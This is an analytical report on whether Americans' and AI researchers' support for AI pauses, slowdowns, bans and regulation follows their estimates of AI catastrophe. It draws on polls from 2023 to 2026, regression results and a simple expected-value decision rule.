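# Whether public and expert AI policy preferences follow their catastrophe estimates

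## What it means for a policy view to follow a risk estimate

Researchers who survey opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) often ask people both how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster and what AI policies they want. A person's catastrophe estimate, informally "p(doom)", is the probability they give for such a disaster, either as a number or in words such as "not at all likely". The policies include a slowdown, in which AI development continues at a lower speed; a pause, which temporarily halts some or all development of more capable AI; a ban on building some kind of AI, such as AI smarter than humans; and regulation, for example by an agency that oversees AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. A person may well favour one of these and reject another.

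Many people expect views on AI policy to depend on how dangerous people think AI is. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, which caused widespread alarm online. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), pointed out that hardly anyone would accept such odds from an aircraft or a drug. Inside a lab, people can use the same 10% to mean that they are very uncertain about an unprecedented technology.

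Large surveys suggest that it is not rare for a member of the public to think extinction from AI is unlikely and still want a pause, or for an AI researcher to put the probability at 10% and not want a slowdown. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51% of US adults backed a pause on certain AI research, while 22% thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely. Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed published AI researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction, and about 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future. Opinion in the field may have changed since then. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of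 leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development.

People use "follow" for at least three different claims about how a policy view relates to a risk estimate. Whether the citizen or the researcher is confused depends on which claim is meant.

### Levels, associations and effects

A level comparison sets a group's typical catastrophe estimate beside the share of the group that backs a policy. It needs only two published percentages. If 51% of adults back a pause and only 22% call extinction at least moderately likely, then at least 29% of adults back the pause without calling extinction even moderately likely. The same arithmetic shows much less about the researchers. About 65% did not choose slower progress and 38% to 51% gave an estimate of at least 10%, so the two groups may overlap by as little as about 3% to 17% of all researchers. These totals therefore leave open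 the possibility that most of the researchers with high estimates want slower progress.

Policy views follow risk estimates if people with higher estimates also tend to want stricter policy. Testing this requires both a risk estimate and a policy preference from each respondent. A group can have low estimates and high support overall and still show a strong association, if its few worried members support the policy more than everyone else does.

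Even a strong association between risk estimates and policy views doesn't show that changing a person's estimate would change the policy they want. Someone who distrusts technology companies may both expect disaster and want a ban because of that distrust. Someone who already wants AI stopped to protect their job may agree that it could kill everyone because that fits their general view. In both cases, lowering the estimate might not change the policy view. Evidence of a causal effect has to come from an experiment in which researchers give a random half of the respondents information that shifts their estimates, then compare the two halves' policy answers. But an article about AI escaping human control may raise a reader's estimate and also reduce their trust in the companies, so the researchers have to check what else the information changed.

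### Correlations, coefficients and composite scales

Most of the evidence on association consists of correlations and regression coefficients. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides examples that show how to read them. The paper uses a 2023 survey in which 1,099 US adults rated their agreement with statements about AI from 1 to 7.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of their answer to the other, while at 1 the prediction is always exact. Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and 0.64 with support for bans. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the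 other. A correlation of 0.60 therefore corresponds to 36%, which is a lot for opinion data but leaves most of the variation unaccounted for.

A standardised regression coefficient is the predicted difference in an outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor is one standard deviation higher and the others stay fixed. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of answers from their average.) For perceived risk and support for slowing AI down, the coefficient was 0.49. One standard deviation was 1.62 points on the risk scale and 1.56 points on the slowdown scale. If two people are alike in age, politics, trust and the other characteristics in the model, but one scores 1.62 points higher on risk, the model predicts that this person will score 0.49 × 1.56, or about 0.76 points, higher on support for a slowdown. For bans, the coefficient was 0.59 and the corresponding difference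 is a little under one point.

The estimated link between an attitude and a policy view depends heavily on which other variables are held fixed. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model of support for an AI slowdown, the coefficient for trust in AI technology went from −0.37 to −0.18. People who trust AI also tend to see less risk in it, so the first coefficient included some of the association with slowdown support that trust shares with perceived risk.

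"Perceived risk" here is a composite scale that averages four items, only one of which concerns extinction. The other three concern harm to the respondent personally, to people in the USA and to future generations. Someone who strongly disagrees that AI is likely to cause extinction, scoring 1, but gives each of the other items a 6 would average 4.75. That is above the sample mean of 4.56, so she would count as more worried than average despite rejecting extinction. The correlations of 0.60 and 0.64 therefore describe how policy views relate to a broad sense that AI is harmful. They may also hold for catastrophe estimates, but the composite can't show whether they do. Even the extinction item measures agreement with a statement rather than a probability.

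### A simple decision rule

None of this yet tells us what policy a person with a given estimate ought to want. For that we need some account of how an estimate bears on a choice, and a simple one will do. A person backs a measure if

p × r × L + H > C

Here p is the catastrophe estimate, r is the share of that risk the measure would remove, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. H is the other harms the measure would avert, such as lost jobs or fraud. C is all the measure's downsides, including forgone or delayed benefits of AI. L, H and C can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for all three.

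In this example, H is 0, L is 1,000 and C is 1. The thousand-to-one ratio of L to C is less extreme than it looks. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so the ratio would be the same for someone who counts only her own life, at that value, and considers a measure that costs her $10,000.

The citizen puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and expects a pause to remove a tenth of it. Her expected gain is 0.02 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 2, which exceeds the cost of 1, so she supports the pause. If the researcher doubles his estimate to 20% but thinks the proposed measure would remove only 0.2% of the risk, his expected gain is 0.20 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 0.4, so he opposes it. Both reason correctly from their beliefs, and they agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and on the cost of the measure. He opposes it, despite a risk estimate ten times hers, because he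 expects it to remove a much smaller share of the risk.

Such disagreement is easy to find in the real debate, because r applies to a particular measure, not to "slowing down" in general. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by a single company could start at once but "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, as Dawn reported. It would mainly change which company is in front. According to The Irish Times (2026), Anthropic also warned that badly coordinated slowdowns could reduce safety overall if less cautious developers carried on. In the rule, that is a negative r, so the higher a person's estimate, the more firmly that person should oppose the measure. Question wording can remove this consideration. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a researcher who followed the instruction could not reject slower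 progress on the ground that rivals would race ahead. He would need another reason, such as doubting that extra time makes AI safer or placing a high value on what AI would bring.

Economists have used similar rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford derives the best level of safety spending, relative to consumption, by multiplying how effectively spending reduces the risk, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. With cautious values (an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption), the result is 1.8%. If the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero.

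The value placed on AI's benefits can change the answer just as much. In slides on whether to develop AI that brings rapid growth and a one-time chance of killing everyone, Jones (2025) calculates that a person who values each doubling of consumption equally would accept a 33% risk. Someone for whom extra wealth loses value faster would accept 2% or less. If AI would also halve death rates, even a quite risk-averse person would accept about 25%. For similar reasons, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, under risk aversion they consider realistic, a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to develop such AI at all unless the risk can be eliminated.

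*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives an extreme example of how someone could estimate a very high chance of catastrophe and still want to go ahead, without making an arithmetic error. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful launch of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise this to 1,400 by defeating ageing. Launching at once then increases life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If the gain were only 20 years, the threshold would be one in three. The calculation compares launching now with never launching and counts only people alive today, so it is not an argument against a short delay. A short delay is often the best choice in Bostrom's fuller models, although they also imply that waiting gains little where safety research is progressing slowly. Häggström,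 who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, calls the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Saturation

When H is 0, the rule implies that a person supports a measure once p exceeds C divided by r × L. This threshold is 1% if r is 10%, and 50% if r is 0.2%. The table gives the gain, p × r × L, for five estimates, to compare with a cost of 1.

| Catastrophe estimate | Gain if the measure removes 10% of the risk | Gain if it removes 0.2% |
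|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 (oppose) | 0.01 (oppose) |
| 2% | 2 (support) | 0.04 (oppose) |
| 20% | 20 (support) | 0.4 (oppose) |
| 50% | 50 (support) | 1 (break-even) |
| 80% | 80 (support) | 1.6 (support) |

Suppose everybody in a population believes the measure removes 10% of the risk and would support it unless their estimate, p, fell below 1%. If nobody's estimate is below 2%, everybody supports the measure, and a yes-or-no poll will find no correlation between estimates and support even though every respondent has reasoned from p. This is saturation, where estimates are already past the threshold and raising them further does not change the answer. A question about strength of support might recover some of the link, since the measure removes 25 times as much risk at 50% as at 2%, but only until respondents reach the top of the answer scale.

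Disagreement about r can also hide the link. If half the population believes the measure removes 10% of the risk and the other half believes it removes 0.2%, half of the people who estimate the risk at 2% support the measure, as do half of those who estimate it at 40%. Between the two groups' thresholds for support, a person's risk estimate doesn't help predict their answer, while their belief about r predicts it perfectly.

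The rule tests whether a person's answers are consistent, and does not describe how she reached them. Few people answering a poll multiply anything, many will never have asked themselves what share of a risk a pause would remove, and a person who thinks it wrong to build such machines whatever the consequences has no use for p. Under the rule, low estimates alongside high support are not in themselves inconsistent. A 2% chance of losing everything is ample reason to support a measure that works tolerably well and has few drawbacks. If H alone exceeds C, support is justified even with an estimate of zero. To show that a respondent is inconsistent, a pollster would have to ask what she thinks the pause would achieve, what else she hopes it would prevent and what drawbacks she expects it to have.

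## What the public says about AI risk and AI policy

### The newest polls

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said that AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Other polls put the share answering "too fast" at 63% in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 71% in May (YouGov, 2026). Part of that difference probably comes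 from people with no firm view, since Pew counted 16% who were not sure, whereas YouGov's three answers add up to 100%.

A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to act on it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, came closer to a policy question by offering four options for what US AI companies should do. Among adults, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, similarly reported as its headline finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

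The newest national question about the likelihood of catastrophe comes from a poll that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact figure. A Chinese-language article by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), has a fuller breakdown that is consistent with the other two reports. In that breakdown, 17% were almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. The rest could not answer. In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough that development should pause, and 31% wanted to continue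 because of the benefits.

In the Politico poll, more adults see at least a moderate chance of destruction (63%) than back a pause (48%). This reverses the more familiar pattern, which Elsey and Moss found in April 2023, when 51% backed a pause and 22% called extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely. At least 15% of adults in the Politico poll therefore see a moderate or greater chance of destruction but do not back a pause, a combination usually associated with AI researchers. The totals are also consistent with every supporter of a pause being among the 63%.

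When the risk question is worded differently, belief in the risk again falls below support for a pause. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is well below the 48% who backed a pause three months later, although the later poll covered all adults. The two polls' risk figures need not conflict, because someone who puts the risk at 20% might well call it a moderate chance but probably wouldn't call it likely.

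In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The total, 73%, is close to the 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop. But Elsey and Moss warned in 2023 that people may report concern because they think an outcome is probable, because they think it would be terrible, or because they feel anxious about it. Only the first of these is a catastrophe estimate. The share of Americans who take the possibility of destruction by AI seriously ranges from 17% to 78%, depending on whether one counts only those who think it almost certain or everyone who sees at least a small risk. Support for a pause falls in the middle of that range, so whether the public's policy views look out of proportion to its estimates depends on the threshold one picks.

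### What has changed since 2023

Most of the apparent rise in the share of worried Americans, from 22% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, may come from the wording of the questions. Elsey and Moss gave a time limit, which made a large difference. Only 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The Politico question, as reported, had no limit. A YouGov poll from the same month as Elsey and Moss's also had no limit, and 44% called extinction from AI very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%). The rise from 44% to 63% is much smaller, and some of it may also come from wording, since "at least a moderate chance" is arguably easier to agree with than "somewhat likely".

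Both polls were taken when the public was paying unusual attention to AI risk, so neither shows what people think at other times. Elsey and Moss ran their poll shortly after an open letter had called for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Politico's poll began just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the leading US firms to cooperate on slowing down.

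Repeated poll questions are better evidence of a trend, and they show that American worry about AI eased for a year or two and then came back, rather than climbing steadily since ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov polled were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, and it rose again during 2025, according to YouGov (2025). Attitudes to AI in general followed a similar path, improving for two years and then cooling in 2026, most of all among young adults, according to Gallup (2026).

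Concern about AI ending humanity rebounded mainly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest round, reported in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Trust in AI also shifted along party lines. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but by August 2026 those figures had almost exactly reversed, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

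Policy views show some of the same division. Elsey and Moss found no party differences in support for a pause in 2023, but in the Politico poll, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted one, compared with 44% of Trump voters. In early May 2026, 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving "too fast", and 66% said so three weeks later in answer to a similar question (YouGov, 2026). In September, AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats held this view. The Democratic figure was about the same as in the first YouGov poll. One possible explanation for the lower Republican figure is that President Trump had by then publicly opposed slowing down, arguing that China would gain. Another is that YouGov and AP-NORC reach different kinds of Republicans, and polls from only two firms can't show which explanation is right.

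Harris and Trump voters differed somewhat more on a pause than on the risk of destruction. 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, and the same share of each group was almost certain of it. The gap on a pause was 14 points, and 40% of Trump voters, compared with 28% of Harris voters, wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. Some of the difference between the parties therefore seems to come from what people hope to gain from AI, or from whom they listen to, and not only from how dangerous they think it is.

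Overall support for restraint has hardly changed. Support for some kind of pause ranged from 49% to 61% in 2023 polls, with one outlier, and the Politico figure for 2026 is 48%. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours regulation, lists an August 2023 survey in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and a March 2026 Ipsos survey in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needs to slow down. Dissatisfaction with the government has grown a little. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share saying the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, in response to the same question.

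These figures show no increase in the share of Americans who want a pause or a slowdown, although one would expect an increase if Americans really have become more worried since 2024. This is weak evidence against a close link between worry and policy preferences, because the policy questions changed from poll to poll and those changes could easily hide a real rise of five or even ten points. Many of the people whose worry grew may also have favoured restraint already, so their answers on policy would not have changed.

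### How the question changes the answer

The effect of wording is especially clear in polls on whether companies should stop until AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered this as one of four options, 30% chose it. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, sponsored a survey of 2,000 adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In that survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two thirds favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which also advocates caution, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed that no company should build AI smarter than humans before demonstrating that people can control it, and 82% agreed, according to *The AI Safety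 Majority*.

These three answers express much the same wish, but support ranges from 30% to 82%. Public opinion did not change that much in a year. The Quinnipiac poll offered a milder option, "slow down", which 47% chose. The AI Policy Institute's respondents could only agree or disagree, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. The questions also differ in what would be stopped. "Powerful AI systems" may sound like the next version of a chatbot that the respondent uses at work, while "smarter-than-human AI" sounds like something that nobody needs yet. Both sponsors of the higher figures want the policy they asked about, which is a reason to read their questions closely but doesn't make the answers false.

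The table sets some of the main results side by side, in order of support.

| Proposal | Poll | In favour | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% | 9% opposed |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show it can be controlled | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | |
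| A federal agency for AI like the Food and Drug Administration | Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 70% | 21% opposed |
| AI development needs to slow down | Ipsos, March 2026, in Public Citizen | 66% | |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | just under two thirds | |
| Pause on certain AI research | Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 51% | 25% opposed |
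| Pause in AI development | Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | 48% | 31% wanted to continue |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% | 47% chose slowing down |

Support doesn't fall steadily as proposals get stricter. A ban on smarter-than-human AI until someone proves it can be controlled would restrict companies for longer than a short pause would, but it gets far more support. People seem to respond to the condition ("until it is safe") and to how remote the banned technology is at least as much as to the severity of the measure. However, *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023), which draws on about 28 surveys, concluded that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but not an outright ban on AI.

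Offering a middle option also has a large effect on questions about a slowdown. In a 2023 Public First poll that let people say AI development should continue at about the same pace, 39% chose that answer, 33% chose slowing down and 11% chose speeding up. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters that year to choose between slowing down and developing AI more quickly, 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose the faster course. In both polls, far more people wanted AI to go slower than faster, but support for slowing down was more than twice as high in the second. The likely reason is that many Americans don't object to the present pace but choose slowing down when keeping that pace isn't an option.

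Mentioning opposition to a policy in a survey question changes support less than one might expect. In 2023, YouGov tried three versions of its pause question and found 58% to 61% support. The version that included a short statement of opposition got 60%. Elsey and Moss found 51% support with a more cautious question, which said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter and that others disagreed. They think the more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. Their figure is at most 10 points below YouGov's, and support was still twice as high as opposition.

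Naming a specific tradeoff affects poll answers more than a general counter-argument does, and the effect depends on the tradeoff. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a 2025 Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs. Support for caution can also stay high when a question mentions China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But voters could choose careful development and still hope that the US would keep its lead. Politico's poll removed that possibility by asking whether it would be acceptable for the US to fall behind other countries in order to make AI safer. Only 43% said yes, and 37% would rather accept the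 risk to keep the lead. In the decision rule, this question raises C, the cost of the measure, and the majority for caution shrinks to a narrow plurality.

Of all the policies, regulation gets the broadest support, as long as its content is left unspecified. Gallup found that 97% of Americans want rules for AI safety and security, but only 54% said the US government should write them, and 53% wanted companies to draw up a shared set. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. The Rutgers researchers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favour strict regulation.

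Support for a particular regulator is lower and varies more between polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about a federal AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Elsey and Moss asked almost the same question three months later and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Opinion may have shifted in between, as AI was constantly in the news. The samples may also have differed, since Monmouth polled only 805 people. Because near-identical wording produced support figures 15 points apart, smaller differences between polls on AI deserve little weight.

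### How much people care

AI ranks low among the problems that Americans want their politicians to solve. In the poll that Jain reports, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Because 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, fewer than one in eight of those who thought it likely put AI in their top two. AI Impacts, using Gallup's regular question about the country's most important problem, reports that less than 1% named AI in 2023. Part of the increase from under 1% to 6% comes from the difference between the questions, since voters are more likely to mention AI when they can name two issues instead of one.

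People also worried little about AI from day to day, at least in 2023. Elsey and Moss found that 72% worried only a little or not at all about its negative effects in their daily lives, while 51% backed a pause in the same survey. When they asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI. People can support a pause on something that hardly worries them, just as they can support stricter rules for chemical plants in another state, because stating support requires nothing more of them.

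People who think AI is likely to kill everyone but still rank it below other issues are harder to understand. They may have meant "likely at some point" and find grocery prices more urgent this year. They may not believe their answer the way they believe it will rain tomorrow. Or they may think nothing can be done, which in the decision rule is an r close to zero. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its September poll, brought up the film *Terminator*, spoke of self-driving trucks taking his job, and said he had no way to control where AI was going. Voters who look to a party for help have no obvious choice, since 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

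Low salience helps to explain why wording matters so much. Someone who has never considered a pause has to decide on the spot, and will rely on whatever the question supplies, such as a list of famous signatories or a mention of China. Elsey and Moss worried about this and called such answers "pseudo-opinions". Like them, I would not dismiss these answers, because across sponsors, years and wordings, more Americans want AI to go slower than want it to go faster.

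 What is soft is the choice of measure and the price people would pay for it.

It is also unclear how many votes depend on these views. Public Citizen cites a poll in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. But AI is among the top two issues for only 6%, so most of those voters would presumably choose their candidate on other grounds. Jain expects that to change if the harm becomes visible, and compares AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but it was hard to tell from polls how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Jain's poll predates the resignations and warnings of September 2026, which may already have made AI a higher priority for voters.

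## Whether people with higher estimates want stricter policy

In two US surveys from 2023, respondents who saw more danger from AI were more likely to want it slowed or stopped. The surveys measured perceived danger in different ways, and only one separated belief in extinction from other worries.

### Belief in extinction and support for a pause

Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 50 years, how much they worried about AI in daily life, and whether they expected it to do more good or more harm. They used these answers in a single regression to predict support for a pause, together with age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. People who thought extinction more likely were more supportive of a pause than others with the same background, level of worry and expected balance of good and harm. Support was also higher among people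 who worried more or expected more harm. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

The model treats the extinction answers as ordered steps. Support can move in only one direction as the answers rise from "not at all likely", but some steps can change it more than others. This suits the question because, under the decision rule, moving from "not at all" to "slightly" likely could be enough to make a pause seem worthwhile, and further steps might change nothing. Elsey and Moss show the sizes of these associations only in charts, so their result gives a direction but no coefficient to compare with those from other surveys.

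This is a demanding test because the regression holds worry and expected harm fixed. If someone comes to believe that AI may well kill everyone, starts to worry, and supports a pause because of that worry, the regression counts her support as an effect of worry. Controlling for whether people expect AI to do more good than harm probably removes even more of the link between belief in extinction and support for a pause, since hardly anyone who expects extinction will also expect more good than harm. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may use that question to express everything they like or dislike about AI. The total link is therefore probably larger than what remains after these controls. But the model doesn't measure trust in technology companies, and distrust could account for some of what remains.

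People with higher estimates were more supportive of a pause, but this becomes clear only when the model controls for age and sex. Comparing only age groups would suggest the opposite, because the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, while the belief that extinction was at all likely became less common with age. Women were also more supportive than men, although they were more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Older people and women evidently had other reasons for wanting a pause.

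The results were weaker for a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Belief in extinction from AI and worry about AI both tended to go with support for the regulator, but Elsey and Moss do not consider these associations robust, so there may be no link. People who expected more good than harm from AI were still more likely to oppose the regulator.

The difference has several possible explanations. Respondents could answer the regulator question only with yes or no, which gives less information about each person's view than a graded scale of support. Democrats also favored the regulator more than Republicans did, while the parties did not differ on the pause. Elsey and Moss think some respondents may have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. A Republican who fears extinction but distrusts federal agencies could then support the pause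 and reject the regulator. In terms of the decision rule, he would expect the regulator to remove very little of the risk.

### A stronger link, but a broader measure of risk

Bullock and colleagues found a much closer relationship in their survey, which ran from May to July 2023. Their slowdown scale averages responses to three statements, on public campaigns to slow AI down, government regulation that slows it down, and opposition to such regulation, which is reverse-scored. Their ban scale covers a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AI. Perceived risk correlated with these two scales at 0.60 and 0.64, the figures given earlier.

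The researchers built their regressions in three steps. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI explained only 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% for bans. Adding three kinds of trust raised these figures to 28% and 20%, and then adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

The share of variation attributed to each predictor depends on the order in which the predictors enter the model. Perceived risk entered last, so its 18 percentage points for slowdown support and 26 for bans include only variation that the other predictors could not explain. Based on the squared correlations, perceived risk on its own accounts for about 36% of the variation in slowdown support and 41% for bans. Adding all the other predictors, from age to trust, raises these figures by roughly 10 and 5 points. Perceived risk alone therefore accounts for most of the variation that the full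 model explains.

Even so, the full model leaves more than half the variation unexplained. Bullock and colleagues estimated the equations for slowdowns and bans together and found a correlation of 0.37 between the errors in the two equations. People who wanted a slowdown more than their risk perceptions, trust and background would suggest also tended to want bans more than expected. Something outside the model, perhaps a moral objection or a general dislike of fast change, seems to push people towards both.

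However, only one of the four items in the risk scale concerns extinction, and respondents agreed with it least. Average agreement that AI is likely to cause extinction was 3.86 out of 7, just below the neutral midpoint, compared with 4.39 for harm to the respondent personally, 4.94 for harm to people in the USA and 5.07 for harm to future generations.

Bullock and colleagues report a reliability of 0.88 for the four-item scale, which by the standard formula implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between items. The extinction item therefore very probably correlates with policy support too, but it might do so only because people who expect extinction also expect other harms. Two items that correlate at 0.65 share about 42% of their variation, so many people still answer them quite differently.

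The paper doesn't analyze the items separately, but the data are public, so anyone could. The first analysis would replace the four-item scale with the extinction item alone to see how far the coefficients of 0.49 and 0.59 fall. The next would put the extinction item and the average of the other three in the same model. If the extinction item keeps a clear coefficient, it predicts policy preferences beyond what ordinary fears of harm predict. A coefficient near zero would be harder to interpret, because a single question is noisier than an average of three, and noise weakens its measured relationship with policy preferences. The most informative comparison would be between people who reject extinction but expect other harms and people who expect both.

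Researchers could also analyse the policy items separately. Belief in extinction from AI should predict support for banning smarter-than-human AI, or the data centres used to train it, more strongly than support for banning sentient machines, because a machine can be dangerous without being sentient. If it predicts support for all three bans equally well, the extinction item probably reflects general hostility to AI.

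Some of the correlation may also come from how the questions are worded. On all four risk items and all three ban items, agreeing is the worried or restrictive answer, so a person who tends to agree with statements regardless of content will appear both worried and in favor of bans. The reversed item in the slowdown scale allows a rough check. Average agreement was 4.90 with the statement supporting regulation that slows AI down and 3.40 with the statement opposing it. Perfectly consistent answers would add up to 8, and these add up to 8.3, so respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing. Bullock and colleagues found in a different check that a single underlying factor captured 37% of the variation in their main variables, below the 50% that researchers usually treat as a warning sign. They call this suggestive, not definitive. The tendency to agree is unlikely to produce a correlation of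 0.6 by itself, but the true figure may well be somewhat lower.

### Trust in governments, companies and AI

People's opinions of those who build AI and those who would restrain it also help predict their policy support. The table gives the standardised coefficients from Bullock and colleagues' models before and after they added perceived risk.

| Predictor | Slowdown, without risk | Slowdown, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
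|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

Controlling for perceived risk removes about half of the link between trust in AI technology and opposition to either bans or a slowdown. For trust in companies, it removes about half of the link with opposition to a slowdown and all of the link with opposition to bans. Among people who think AI is equally dangerous, those who trust OpenAI or Google more are no less likely to want smarter-than-human AI banned.

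Among all respondents, those who trusted the government more were less supportive of a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28 for the question that asked directly about trust. They were also less supportive of bans (−0.20). This is because they also tended to trust companies (0.68) and AI technology (0.62), and both kinds of trust go with opposition to restrictions. Most supporters of a slowdown distrust the whole set of institutions around AI. In a comparison of people who trust companies and AI equally, those who trust the government more are somewhat more supportive of restrictions (the coefficient turns positive).

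Much of that confidence is about what governments can do, since two of the three questions in the government-trust index are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI development. When Bullock and colleagues used only the direct question about trust, the coefficients in the full models fell from 0.16 and 0.12 to 0.08 each. This fits the decision rule, in which a person has less reason to back a measure she thinks the government could not enforce, however high her catastrophe estimate.

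Trust looks less important in a newer and larger survey. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 whether AI requires regulation. With trust, background and country held fixed, people who saw AI as a risk supported regulation more than those who saw it as an opportunity, by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale. People with high trust in technology firms supported it 0.13 points more than those with low trust, and the equivalent difference for trust in government was 0.12 points. Both trust differences are only about 1.6 times their standard errors, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

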